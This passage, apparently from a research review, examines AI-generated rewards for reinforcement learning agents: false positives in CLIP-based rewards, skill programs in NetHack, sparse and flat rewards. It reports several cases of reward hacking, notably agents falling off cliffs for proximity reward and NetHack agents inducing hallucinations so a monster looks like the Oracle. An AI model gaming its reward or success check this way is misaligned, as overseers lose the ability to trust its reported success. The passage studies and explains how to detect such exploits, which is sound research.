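| Rotate an object | −4.65 | −4.61 | −4.68 | −33.98 |

On the first task, the score clearly separates the correct episode from all three alternatives. On the other two, it reflects whether the episode belongs to the instruction but hardly distinguishes doing the task from doing it backwards or doing nothing. An agent trained on the rotation score would therefore gain little extra reward by rotating anything.

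Even the first row is weaker evidence than it seems, because this version of the model had trained on reversed and frozen episodes as examples of failure. A version trained only on correct episodes gave −4.56 to the correct episode, −5.72 to the reversed one and −7.16 to the frozen one. Lubana and colleagues suspect that the model may be using an episode's length to identify the instruction, since different tasks take different numbers of steps. They did not train any agents, so their results do not show whether a reward that passes this test produces a good policy.

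### Where cosine similarity gives false positives

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, describe two ways cosine similarity produces false positives. In *state entanglement*, two descriptions share most of their words but lead to different outcomes, as with "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill". In *composition insensitivity*, the score depends too little on whether the agent completed every part of the task, or in what order. For "pick up a tool, then fix a machine", an agent may earn a high score just for picking up the tool.

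To test whether CLIP could detect mismatches between an episode and its instruction, researchers fine-tuned it on expert play in three games and then altered matching pairs. They reversed episodes or added "do not" to instructions. They also joined two tasks, then swapped their order in only the episode or only the instruction, or cut off one half. The altered pairs still got high scores, even though the fine-tuning had included similar pairs as negative examples.

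Huang and colleagues then used the fine-tuned models to train agents on Crafter, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, and a Minigrid task in which the agent must touch objects in a given order. A fixed list of written instructions guided the agent through each game, and the VLM scored the agent's progress on one instruction at a time. They tested two rewards, Pixl2R, which was based on only the current frame, and ELLM-, a variant of ELLM that was based on changes over recent frames. For comparison, other agents received DEIR, a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The results combine the success rates on individual steps, and higher is better. BiMI is their proposed correction.

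| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| ELLM- with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI, plus DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- with BiMI, plus DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

Without the correction, both VLM rewards did worse than no extra reward in all three games, even on Crafter, where the models had a precision of 0.98 on held-out test pairs. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to situations in training that the test pairs did not cover. Another possible cause on Crafter is the fixed list of instructions, which did not allow for emergencies such as a zombie attack, so following it could hurt the agent even with perfect scoring.

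### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

In a cleaner experiment without the VLM, Huang and colleagues read the agent's position directly from the game Montezuma's Revenge and built rewards with known flaws. The agent had to get through three rooms and leave by a particular door. It also received the novelty bonus RND.

With RND alone, agents reached the exit 100% of the time. Adding a perfect reward for each instruction kept success at 100% and sped up learning slightly. When agents also earned a small reward for getting near each target, success fell to 73.3%. They could collect this reward by falling off a cliff near a target. When the reward ignored the order of the instructions, success fell to 16.7%. Agents kept collecting the reward for walking to the door without first fetching the key that opens it.

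In a separate test, Huang and colleagues either deleted some of the correct rewards or added one-off rewards of 0.1 at wrong locations. The added rewards did more damage. A missing reward leaves the agent without guidance at one point, but a misplaced one attracts it to the wrong place, and the more often it goes there, the more it learns from misleading experience. They support this with a mathematical argument, but it compares upper limits on the performance loss, and a higher limit does not necessarily mean a larger loss.

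The conclusion also depends on what else guides the agent. Huang and colleagues treat RND alone as the extreme case of false negatives, because the agent gets no reward for following instructions. That case looks harmless because RND can solve the task by itself. Agents never reached the exit without RND or an instruction reward, but a perfect instruction reward alone raised their success rate to 100%. Missing rewards can therefore be just as damaging when the agent has no other way to explore. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks may exaggerate the harm of false positives because rewards in them are extremely rare.

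### Rewarding less often

Their correction, BiMI (Binary Mutual Information), makes the reward stricter in two ways. It pays once, when the score for an instruction passes a threshold q, and then moves on to the next instruction. It also pays less for instructions that pass the threshold suspiciously often:

reward = max(1 − p, 0) if the score is at least q, and 0 otherwise

Here p is the share of steps in the previous training round on which that instruction passed. If "climb the ladder" passed on 30% of those steps, passing it now gives a reward of 0.7.

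Huang and colleagues set the threshold q so that about 90% of known correct pairs pass. This limits missed successes but not false positives, because the calibration set contains no failures. A designer who mainly wants to avoid false positives should also check the threshold on failed episodes.

BiMI tripled Pixl2R's result on Minigrid, from 12.4 to 37.5. On Crafter it made both rewards worse, because the agent has to repeat actions such as drinking to survive, and the formula penalizes frequent success. Using the one-off reward without the frequency penalty gave a small improvement there. Adding the corrected rewards to DEIR, the more demanding comparison, clearly improved results on Montezuma's Revenge, made almost no difference on Minigrid and worsened them on Crafter.

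The models in this study were fairly small CLIP encoders, but newer models can also accept too many failures as successes. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-VL, a recent VLM, to judge videos of a robot arm doing tasks such as stacking blocks and scooping peanuts. They compared its plain yes-or-no answers with human labels on 40 episodes. The model accepted 15 of the 22 successes and 8 of the 18 failures, so about a third of the episodes it accepted were failures.

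They then counted an episode as a success only if the model gave the answer "yes" a probability above 0.8, and false positives dropped substantially. The stricter rule suited their method, in which a second model generates 500 imaginary episodes per task and the robot's policy learns to imitate the accepted ones. With hundreds of episodes available, losing a success does less harm than training the policy to imitate a failure. After two rounds, average success on the real robot rose from 46.0% to 86.8%, compared with 75.2% for a policy that imitated only successful real episodes. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the threshold, since the two methods also use different amounts of data.

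A high threshold is riskier when the agent has to learn from its own rare successes. If the judge rejects most of them, the agent may receive no reward.

### Watching the agent during training

Once training starts, the designer should track success separately from the generated reward. If reward keeps rising while success stays flat, reward hacking is the likely cause. The separate measure also helps the designer choose which version of the agent to keep. Rocamonde and colleagues picked the version with the highest CLIP reward and then had a person judge it. Without the human check, choosing by reward would favour an agent that had learned to exploit CLIP. They call independent monitoring crucial for agents trained on automated feedback.

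If there is no automatic test of success, people can periodically label a fresh sample of high-reward episodes. Mapping where the agent earns reward can also help. In Montezuma's Revenge, Huang and colleagues found rewards scattered across large parts of the room, including for falling off cliffs. Minigrid has no fixed view to map, so they counted the steps between each reward and the moment the agent reached the goal. Some rewards were false positives that came too early, and others came only after the agent had reached the goal.

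A flawed reward does not always lead to reward hacking. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied language models trained to write programs, with test suites that let some wrong programs pass. The share of these false passes did not measurably rise in any of the 12 training runs, while the rate of genuine passes went up. A flaw may do little damage if the model cannot easily find and repeat the behaviour that exploits it. Measuring a flaw before training therefore shows how large the risk is, but not whether the model will exploit it.

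### The hallucinated Oracle

Even a separate success test can be wrong, as Klissarov and colleagues found when they trained Motif agents to find the Oracle in NetHack. The Oracle is more than five levels down, and the environment gives a reward of 50 when the agent finds it. Agents trained on both this reward and Motif's learned reward seemed to succeed, where earlier methods had made no real progress without human demonstrations. But when the researchers watched the agents play, they saw that the agents almost never left the first level.

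The agents had learned a different route to success:

1. Survive, often for thousands of turns, until a monster called a yellow mold appears.
2. Kill the mold and eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other characters.
3. Find another monster and avoid attacking it, even if it attacks first.
4. Stay alive until that monster happens to look like the Oracle.

The environment checked only whether a character that looked like the Oracle was nearby, so it recorded a success.

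In this case, the false positive came from the hand-written success test, not the language model. Agents trained on the environment's reward alone never found the trick, and Motif's reward alone generally led to sensible play. Combining the two rewards gave the agent the survival skills to reach the flaw and an incentive to exploit it. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards can produce the intended behaviour separately but unintended behaviour together.

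Comparing reward with success would not have caught the problem, because both went up. Checking the dungeon level would have revealed it, since an agent that stays on the first level cannot have found the Oracle. A designer should therefore track a few conditions that any real success must meet, and watch some successful episodes as well as failures.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. Klissarov and colleagues reworded Motif's prompt, keeping nearly the same meaning, then collected new preferences and trained again. This time the agents went down through the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. The same rewording made no significant difference when the task was to maximise the game score. The researchers suggest that wording matters less when many kinds of behaviour can achieve the goal. A designer could not have told from the two prompts which one would lead to the exploit, so the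 trained agent needs to be checked again after even a small change to the prompt.

Klissarov and colleagues also repaired the success test, so that the agent had to stand beside the Oracle without hallucinating. Agents trained on Motif's reward combined with the environment's reward still solved this version, though less often than the original. Agents trained on Motif's reward alone did only slightly better than those trained with the other methods. Klissarov and colleagues expect that a prompt naming the Oracle would help, because it could steer the agent towards the branch of the dungeon where the Oracle lives.

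## One reward against several skills in NetHack

The Motif agents that learned to hallucinate the Oracle almost never left the first dungeon level. For MaestroMotif, Klissarov and colleagues chose tasks that mostly require travelling through the dungeon, and compared two ways of using AI feedback. In one, the agent learns five skills, each from its own reward, and a program switches between them. In the other, the agent learns each task from a single reward for the whole written task description. Their claim that single rewards fail on complex tasks comes from this experiment, which tests it more directly than any earlier experiment did.

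### Five skills and the code around them

A skill has three parts: a rule for when it may start, a policy that chooses the moves while it runs, and a rule for when it stops. Klissarov and colleagues described five skills in words.

| Skill | Purpose | Preference in the judge's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Discoverer | Explore the current level and survive | Fighting and finding items, but never changing level |
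| Descender | Find a staircase and go down | Going down urgently |
| Ascender | Find a staircase and go up | Going up, whatever the consequences |
| Merchant | Sell items to shopkeepers | Negotiating and selling, but not stealing |
| Worshipper | Identify cursed items at an altar | Using altars to check items rather than to pray |

Motif's procedure turns each description into a reward, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. The observations came from a Motif agent and from recordings of human games, which contained no actions or rewards.

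The penalty for repetition counts only the last 20 steps, whereas Motif's counts the whole episode. The cut-off for a reward is also stricter. Motif rewards any observation that scores above the median, while four of the skills require a score above the 85th percentile and the Discoverer requires one above the 95th.

A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, writes the starting and stopping rules as Python code. Only the Merchant and the Worshipper need a starting rule, which checks the symbols and colours around the player for a shopkeeper or an altar. When it finds one, the current skill stops.

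Another generated program chooses which skill to use during training. It makes the agent explore the first few levels on the way down and again on the way up, and it switches to the Merchant or the Worshipper when their conditions hold. One neural network, with an extra input that identifies the active skill, learns all five policies.

After this training, the skills stay fixed. For a new task, the 405B model reads a description and writes a program that chooses among the skills. It also writes a small simulation that prints which skill the program would pick on each turn. If the printout does not match the intended strategy, the model revises the program, up to three times. This costs a few cents per task.

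One published program is for Discovery Hunger, the task of eating in the Gnomish Mines once hungry and then going to Delphi. It works roughly like this:

1. Go to the level where the Mines branch off and run the Descender. If the agent comes out one level lower but still in the main dungeon, it took the wrong staircase, so run the Ascender and try again.
2. In the Mines, run the Discoverer to find food.
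3. Go back up to the main dungeon.
4. Run the Descender until level 9, the deepest level where Delphi can be, and then the Discoverer.

The program uses variables to remember which parts of the task are done. The printed version marks the food as eaten when it picks the Discoverer for the second time in the Mines, and it never checks whether the agent was hungry. In a separate step, the model writes code that reads such variables from the game, so the record of eating is reliable only if that code corrects it.

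### Destinations, shops and altars

The first six tasks each have one goal. In three of them, the goal is to reach a place, either the Gnomish Mines, Minetown or Delphi. The entrance to the Mines is on a random level from 2 to 4, Minetown is deeper in the Mines, and Delphi is somewhere from level 5 to level 9 of the main dungeon. The other three are scored by how often the agent completes a transaction, gets a price offer that helps to identify an item, or learns at an altar whether an item is cursed.

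Klissarov and colleagues compared MaestroMotif with four alternatives. Two used a single reward generated from the task description, one through Motif's AI feedback and the other through embedding similarity. The third received the true task reward from the environment, combined with the game score. In the fourth, Llama played the game without training, reasoning in words before it acted.

The first three rows of the table show success rates in percent, and the last three show average counts.

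| Task | MaestroMotif | One AI-feedback reward | One embedding reward | Task reward plus game score | Llama playing directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 46 | 9 | 3 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| Delphi | 29 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minetown | 7.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Transactions | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Price offers | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Items checked at altars | 1.60 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

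The gaps are far too large to be noise. On the Gnomish Mines task, the standard error was 1.7 points for MaestroMotif and 2.3 points for the single AI-feedback reward. MaestroMotif's figures are averages over the nine combinations of three skill-training runs and three rounds of program writing.

The reward-trained agents scored low even though each had trained for several GPU-days on the test task itself, while MaestroMotif only recombined skills it already had.

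Klissarov and colleagues also tested agents that maximise the game score, including some that imitated an expert player. These agents scored well but rarely visited the places or used the shops and altars. A high score in NetHack is therefore poor evidence that an agent can follow instructions.

### Three tasks with several parts

The composite tasks require a sequence of goals. This comparison uses the three baselines that take instructions in words: the two single rewards and Llama playing directly.

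| Task | What the agent has to do | MaestroMotif | Each baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Exit | Alternate between the first three levels until it has 20 gold pieces and has defeated 25 monsters, then "try to quit NetHack" | 24.8% | 0% |
| Level Up & Sell | Stay on the first level until experience level 4, then find a shopkeeper, sell a collected item and "survive for another 300 steps" | 7.1% | 0% |
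| Discovery Hunger | Reach Delphi, "but not before discovering the Gnomish Mines" and eating there after getting hungry | 7.9% | 0% |

Some of these zeros were predictable from the first table, so they are weaker evidence against single rewards than they look. Discovery Hunger includes two of the earlier destinations, the Mines and Delphi. If reaching each were independent, MaestroMotif would reach both in 0.46 × 0.29 = 13% of episodes, so its score of 7.9% with a meal in between is about what one would expect. The same calculation for the single AI-feedback reward gives 0.09 × 0.02 = 0.2%. An agent that reaches the two destinations so rarely would score close to zero even if its reward represented the order of the steps perfectly.

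Golden Exit is more informative, because agents trained on Motif's reward already kill monsters, pick up gold and use stairs. The hard part is keeping count and then quitting, which is difficult to express in a reward computed from the recent screen. A program can do both with a few variables.

Even MaestroMotif fails at Level Up & Sell and Discovery Hunger more than nine times out of ten, so splitting these tasks into skills made success possible but not reliable.

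### Controls

MaestroMotif's prompts contain much more information than a task description, so Klissarov and colleagues gave two of the baselines the same information, including the skill descriptions, the advice about the task and the generated program. The agent trained on a single AI-feedback reward still reached the Mines in only 9% of episodes, Delphi in 1.7% and Minetown in 0%. When Llama played the game directly, its success rate on the Mines rose from 0.1% to 0.3%. The researchers did not report this control for the composite tasks.

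This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the single reward failed only because it lacked facts about NetHack. But the information could help the single-reward agent only by changing which of two observations the judge preferred. MaestroMotif turned the same information into a program that used it at every change of skill.

Narrow rewards are not enough on their own either. In another control, Klissarov and colleagues trained each skill in its own episodes, without the program that alternates between them, and most of the skills failed to increase their own rewards. When the skills shared episodes, the simple ones improved first and brought the agent to places where the harder ones could start learning. A Merchant that starts every episode on the first level has to learn to find a shop before it can learn to sell anything, and a single-reward agent faces much the same problem.

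The network's design also affected performance, which collapsed when each skill had its own output layer instead of sharing one network with an extra input identifying the skill. The Discoverer runs almost 50 times as often as the Worshipper, and Klissarov and colleagues suspect that updates for different skills interfered with one another.

In other tests, hiding the player's dungeon level and experience level from the judge cut MaestroMotif to about 30% of its full performance, averaged over the kinds of task. The drop was similar when the judge saw the current statistics but not how they had changed. Leaving out the recordings of human games also lowered performance. A skill reward therefore needs good evidence, just as a single reward does, even when the skill's description is as clear as "go down the dungeon".

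Larger models wrote programs that performed better, and revising the programs after a simulated run helped only the 405B model.

### How much of the gap comes from the single reward

Even if the language model mistranslated the task into a reward, that does not seem to fully explain the failures. The agent with the true task reward needed no translation, yet it reached the Mines in only 3.2% of episodes and never reached Delphi. The agent with the single AI-feedback reward did better.

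The 3.2% shows that a correct reward can still be too hard to learn from, but a correct reward with better guidance might have worked. A reward for reaching a place is sparse, and the game score that Klissarov and colleagues added to it encourages the agent to head down the dungeon whatever the task is. They also left this agent out of the composite comparison, where a reward based on the current screen is most likely to misrepresent the task.

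MaestroMotif had several other advantages over the single-reward agents:

- People chose the skills, and the skills fit the tasks closely. The Merchant suits the shop tasks, the Worshipper suits the altar task, and the two stair skills suit the destinations. Klissarov and colleagues took their landmarks from a players' guide, which limits this concern but does not remove it.
- The prompt for Discovery Hunger explains how the two branches connect and tells the model to look for food with the Discoverer. The program also takes as an input the level where the Mines begin, which a player normally has to discover.
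- The single-reward agents kept Motif's looser cut-off at the median. Motif had worked with most cut-offs in 2023, but on other tasks.
- The training program put the agent in a useful variety of situations, and the experiment with separate episodes shows how much that helped.

Access to the player statistics may be another difference. The paper does not state whether the judge for the single AI-feedback reward saw them. If it did not, the comparison is less fair than it looks, because MaestroMotif kept only about 30% of its performance without them. On the Mines task, 30% of MaestroMotif's score would be about 14%, not far above the single reward's 9%. This estimate is rough because the 30% is an average over several kinds of task.

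The embedding result is even harder to interpret. The paper does not name its pretrained text encoder or explain which text from the game the encoder received and whether it received the whole task description at once. In their October 2024 comparison, Klissarov and colleagues used a small sentence encoder, paraphrase-MiniLM-L3-v2, to compare the current observation with the goal. If MaestroMotif's baseline used the same encoder, its 3% and its zeros partly reflect a weak encoder.

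The experiment is therefore good evidence that skills, programs and shared training together beat a single reward of the kind researchers used in 2024. It does not show how much of the gap comes from the number of rewards. A cleaner comparison would give the single-reward agent the same statistics and cut-offs, and start some of its episodes partway through the task.

### One reward, with and without skills

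MaestroMotif changed both the reward and the actions available to the agent. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) later varied only the actions and kept a single reward, the change in the game score. Their NetHack library, CodeHack, contains 78 skills hand-written in Python, such as exploring a level, fighting a nearby monster or leaving a shop. A language model chose from basic commands, skills or both. All three versions used the same prompt format and the same memory of the map.

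Cupiał and colleagues trained two small language models with reinforcement learning for the same number of updates. The table shows averages before and after training.

| Model | Actions | Score before | Score after | Deepest level before | Deepest level after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Basic commands | 22 | 203 | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both | 79 | 477 | 1.48 | 4.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Skills | 178 | 550 | 2.48 | 4.85 |
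| Qwen 3.5 4B | Basic commands | 36 | 335 | 1.17 | 1.54 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | Both | 92 | 613 | 1.81 | 4.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | Skills | 216 | 675 | 2.45 | 5.51 |

On average, the agent gained 7.2 times as much depth with skills as with basic commands. One reward was enough to train an agent that got past the fifth level on average, as long as each decision covered many moves. This suggests that much of the difficulty in NetHack comes from the number of separate decisions rather than from having only one reward.

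The ratio of 7.2 should be read with care, because the agents were trained on score, not depth. The average gain in score was about 415 points with skills and 240 with basic commands, a ratio of only 1.7. The agents with basic commands did learn from their reward, raising their score about ninefold, but almost entirely on the first two levels. Each update also covered a fixed number of decisions, and a skill can make many moves per decision, so the skill agents played through more of the game in each update.

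The experiment differs from MaestroMotif in other ways that limit the comparison. The reward was the game's own score, not one translated from a written description, and none of the tasks required a particular order. The skills were programs written with knowledge of NetHack, so the agent had to learn when to explore or fight, but not how.

Skills also made a large difference without any training. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached the fourth dungeon level in 84% of games when it could call skills, and in 3% when it had to choose every basic command. Across 14 models, skills cut the average cost of a game from $4.35 to $0.59, because code made most of the moves and the language model made fewer decisions.

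Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that an agent cannot do anything its skills do not cover, and Cupiał and colleagues also examined this limit. In one game, GPT-5 entered a vault where a guard demanded that it drop its gold, but the library had no skill for dropping gold. After several useless calls, the model dropped the gold with basic commands, walked out and went back to using skills. When Cupiał and colleagues removed whole groups of skills from the library, agents that could still use basic commands generally lost less performance than agents that could not. Keeping both skills and basic commands cost more than twice as much per game as skills alone, but preserved nearly all of the dungeon depth.

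### NetHack agents in 2026

MaestroMotif's tasks cover only the early part of NetHack. To win, a player has to retrieve an amulet from the bottom of more than 50 levels and bring it back up, and dying ends the game. In BALROG, a benchmark for language models in games, winning counts as 100% progress. OpenAI's o1-preview led the early results on BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* page with 1.57%. Cupiał and colleagues' best trained agent, a Qwen model that first imitated a larger model and then trained on the score, reached 5.25% on a similar measure.

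Much larger models have since won the game with a different approach. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won on its third attempt, on 21 September 2026, after 37,140 turns. In January, Kenny had still been building the interface between model and game by hand and watching models struggle with it. This time Astra wrote the interface, and Kenny wrote no code and no reward function. The interface sends moves in batches, leaves tedious work to helper programs and stores the model's notes in files. The model could also consult the game's source code.

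These parts resemble the code for routine behaviour and the variables recording what the agent has done, which set MaestroMotif apart from its baselines. *PRO-LONG* (2026) gives separate evidence that such records help. Its coding agent played NetHack significantly better with a searchable log of its experience than without one.

A single win does not show that an agent is reliable. In *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) argue that earlier wins by programs and AI models, including Astra's, were narrow and depended on lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly characters. Their company, Antithesis, used its bug-finding software, with the help of AI agents, to search for winning sequences of moves. It reports finding one within five minutes on nearly 80% of seeds, the numbers that determine a game's random events. Searching for a winning path is a different problem from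 playing an unfamiliar dungeon once, as the agents in MaestroMotif had to.

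## Exploration and credit assignment on long tasks

A correct reward can still be too hard to learn from, as it was for the NetHack agents trained on the true task reward. This happens when the agent almost never earns the reward, or when the reward hardly changes between the behaviors it tries. Both problems get worse as tasks get longer.

### The arithmetic of chance

Suppose a task has five stages in a fixed order, and an untrained agent that reaches a stage completes it by chance 30% of the time. It then completes all five in 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24% of its episodes. If the only reward is for finishing the task, about one episode in 410 contains any reward. The table shows how quickly the agent's practice decreases from one stage to the next.

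| Stage | Episodes that reach it, out of 1,000 | Episodes that complete it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 2 | 300 | 90 |
| 3 | 90 | 27 |
| 4 | 27 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 8.1 | 2.4 |

This assumes the agent does not improve in the meantime and gets one attempt at each stage. With two attempts per stage, the chance of completing a stage is 1 − 0.7² = 51%, and the chance of completing all five rises to 3.5%.

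It also assumes that the 30% holds for an agent that has just completed the earlier stages. Multiplying success rates measured separately for each stage can greatly overestimate overall success. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) chained school maths problems so that each one needed the previous answer. A small language model solved 82.79% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved 68.54% of chains of two, but it solved 35.06%.

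The same multiplication explains why Montezuma's Revenge was hard for early agents. To get the first key, the player has to climb down a ladder, climb down a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb up a third ladder. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) write the chance of getting the key as the product of the chances of these five moves. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

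### The arithmetic of discounting

Discounting can make a distant reward almost worthless even if the agent finds it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 1,000 steps away adds 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004 to the return. Random variation in the nearer rewards can easily hide a difference that small.

Discounting can also change which behaviour is best. Suppose the agent can earn a millionth of a point per step, indefinitely, by standing still. The discounted total is 0.000001/(1 − 0.99) = 0.0001, more than twice the value of the distant reward. The agent would therefore do better to stand still, although the designer wanted it to finish the task.

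A discount factor of 0.999 raises the value of the distant reward to 0.37. But the return then depends on rewards over a much longer period, so it varies more between episodes, and the agent needs more episodes to work out which actions helped. Alternatively, the agent can make fewer decisions. If each decision covers ten steps and the discount applies once per decision, the reward is 100 decisions away and is worth 0.37 even with a discount factor of 0.99.

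### What a dense reward changes

Suppose the agent in the five-stage example also earns a reward for each stage it completes. The first 1,000 episodes contain 300 rewards for stage 1, which is enough to learn from. As the agent improves at stage 1, it reaches stage 2 more often and can learn that too. Once it completes each of the first four stages 90% of the time, it finishes the whole task in about 20% of episodes (0.9⁴ × 0.3). That is about 80 times as often as before, even though it has not improved at stage 5.

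Motwani and colleagues prove for a simplified learner that, when the reward comes only at the end, the ratio of signal to noise in a training update is proportional to N × s, where N is the number of attempts and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds completely. Because s shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, N has to grow exponentially to keep the ratio constant. With a reward for each correct step, N has to grow only in proportion to the number of steps. The proof assumes that each step has its own parameters and that the learner does not forget earlier steps.

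A curriculum that starts with short tasks gives the same improvement, even when the reward comes only at the end. In one experiment, a language model was rewarded only for a correct final answer. Training it on chains of one problem, then two, up to five, raised its accuracy on five-problem chains from 3.57% to 9.82%. Training on five-problem chains alone, with the same amount of compute, lowered accuracy to 1.49%. Both runs used the same reward, so the reward cannot explain the difference.

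Starting episodes close to the goal works in a similar way. Salimans and Chen recorded one human game of Montezuma's Revenge and began training from states near its end. Whenever at least 20% of attempts matched the human's score from there, they moved the start a little earlier. In a toy problem where the agent must choose correctly between two actions N times in a row, this method cuts the learning time from the order of 2ᴺ steps to the order of N². For N = 20, that is a few hundred steps instead of about a million. In the real game, the agent eventually scored 74,500, more than the 71,500 in the recording, although training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors.

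### Rewards that stay flat

A reward at every step helps only if it changes when the agent makes progress. For example, the reward might be the similarity between the camera image and the prompt "a robot gripper lifting a red cube". The image shows a gripper, a table and a cube both at the start of an episode and after the gripper has moved halfway to the cube. The similarity scores for these two images might be 0.210 and 0.212, with random variation of 0.005 from shadows and camera angle, and the score might then jump to 0.26 when the cube leaves the table. The agent can therefore learn very little from the reward until it has lifted the cube by chance.

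Rewards that don't use a text prompt can have the same problem. *SARM* (2025), a method for training robots on long tasks, notes that the distance to a single goal often becomes uninformative or misleading when a task has several stages. According to *Video2STL* (2026), scores computed from a logical formula over a sequence of events can also stay uninformative until the later events occur.

A flat reward can even be perfectly accurate in the usual sense. Suppose a reward gives 0.500 to a hopeless attempt, 0.501 to a better one and 0.502 to the best. It ranks every pair correctly, but the differences are tiny. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that such a reward can make training extremely slow. For language models trained with a standard method, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

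(reward variance)^(−1/3)

The variance here is over the outputs the model currently produces. If this variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises by a factor of 10. Multiplying the reward by a large number does not solve the problem if the score is noisy, because the noise grows too.

The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward. A reward that separates good attempts from excellent ones may give almost the same score to everything an agent does early in training. The designer should therefore measure variance, like precision, on the agent's own behaviour.

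### One prompt against three

*RMTL* (Ateş, Kahraman and Topal, 2026) compared a single prompt with several prompts on the same task. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a cube, with the cube and gripper starting in random positions. The reward came from an image-text encoder with goal-baseline regularization and was averaged over six camera views. All agents also received a bonus of 1 when the simulator detected success.

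One group of agents trained with a single prompt for the whole task. The others trained with three prompts, one at a time:

- *Approach*: the open gripper is centred above the cube.
- *Align*: the gripper is pinching the cube between two fingers.
- *Grasp*: the gripper is lifting the cube.

A simple rule chose the active prompt based on the distance between the gripper and the cube, switching prompts at 15 and 4 centimetres. In a second training phase, a small network called the manager learned to make this choice, starting from the rule's decisions. The table shows success rates over 1,000 test episodes with random starting positions.

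| Agent | Success |
|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0% |
| Three prompts, policy without the hierarchy | 89% |
| Three prompts, rule chooses | 94% |
| Three prompts, learned manager chooses | about 98% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives the rule's result as 84%, so the benefit of the learned manager is uncertain. The gap between one prompt and three is far too large for this discrepancy to explain. Single-prompt agents failed whether they used one camera view or all six.

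The comparison still changes more than the wording, because the rule reads the exact positions of the gripper and cube from the simulator. This gives the three-prompt reward information about progress that the single prompt lacks. Episodes also last only 40 steps. At the experiment's discount factor of 0.95, a reward at the end keeps 13% of its value, so discounting alone cannot explain a success rate of zero. The result is evidence about flat rewards on a short task with several stages, and weaker evidence about tasks that take thousands of steps.

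All of this training used a *reverse curriculum*, which starts the gripper near the cube and moves it further away as the agent improves. The curriculum had five levels, and the agent moved up once its success rate reached 40–50%, depending on the level. Ateş and colleagues say the curriculum is necessary because even the stage prompts give too little signal for learning to begin from a random start. However, they report no run without the curriculum, only the agent's progress through the levels. The agent spent the most time on the hardest levels, which fits their explanation but does not prove it. The single-prompt agents apparently had the curriculum too, since the comparison kept the other training settings fixed. If so, easy starts did not make up for the flat reward.

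Splitting the prompt did not remove every flat stretch in the score. The score for the third prompt levels off once the gripper holds the cube, and the remaining changes are mostly visual noise.

### Partial progress, then collapse

*GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) measured how far agents get on longer tasks before they fail. The system learns rewards from video demonstrations instead of text, but the reward resembles embedding similarity. The system embeds the positions of the objects in the scene and measures how far that embedding is from the average embedding of the demonstrations' final frames. A classifier adds a bonus when the goal seems to have been reached.

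On long tasks, this reward tends to rise in steps, with jumps when a drawer opens or an object lands in its place. GORDON splits the demonstrations at these jumps, learns a separate reward and policy for each stage, and runs the policies in order.

The comparison agents learned from hand-written rewards that used exact positions from the simulator. Some had one reward and one policy for the whole task, and others had a separate reward and policy for each stage. The table shows percentages of test episodes, averaged over five training runs.

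| Task | One reward: stage 1 done | One reward: stages 1 and 2 done | Hand-written stage rewards: full task | GORDON: full task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an item in a drawer | 100.0 | 0.0 | 62.5 | 95.0 |
| Put shoes in a box | 96.2 | 0.0 | 68.7 | 81.5 |
| Take shoes out of a box | 92.0 | 0.0 | 41.2 | 56.2 |
| Empty a container | 20.0 | 0.0 | 23.8 | 64.8 |
| Average | 77.1 | 0.0 | 49.0 | 74.4 |

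With the single reward, the agent usually learned the first stage but never the second. The reward used exact positions, so poor perception cannot be the cause. The same kind of reward produced success rates of 81% to 100% on three short tasks.

Two earlier methods for learning a single reward from videos, XIRL and GraphIRL, also scored 0% on all four long tasks. But they scored below 4% on two of the short tasks too, so their results are weaker evidence about the effect of task length. Protopapa and colleagues did not train an agent on GORDON's own full-task reward for the long tasks, which would have been the most direct comparison.

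The agents with stage rewards also had other help. Each policy trained from states similar to those at the end of the previous stage, so it did not have to reach that point itself. Between stages, a motion planner moved the arm to a suitable starting position. The averages of 49.0% and 74.4% therefore reflect the combined effect of stage rewards, separate policies and later starting points.

Dividing a task into stages also doesn't remove the need for a good reward within each stage. When the task was to put shoes in a box, an agent trained with GORDON's distance reward and no bonus opened the box in 86.4% of episodes, but placed the first shoe in only 2.5% and the second in none. With the learned bonus for completing a stage, the figures were 98.8%, 98.8% and 95.0%. Near the end of a stage, many states are almost equally far from the goal, but only some of them count as success.

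### Too little practice on later stages

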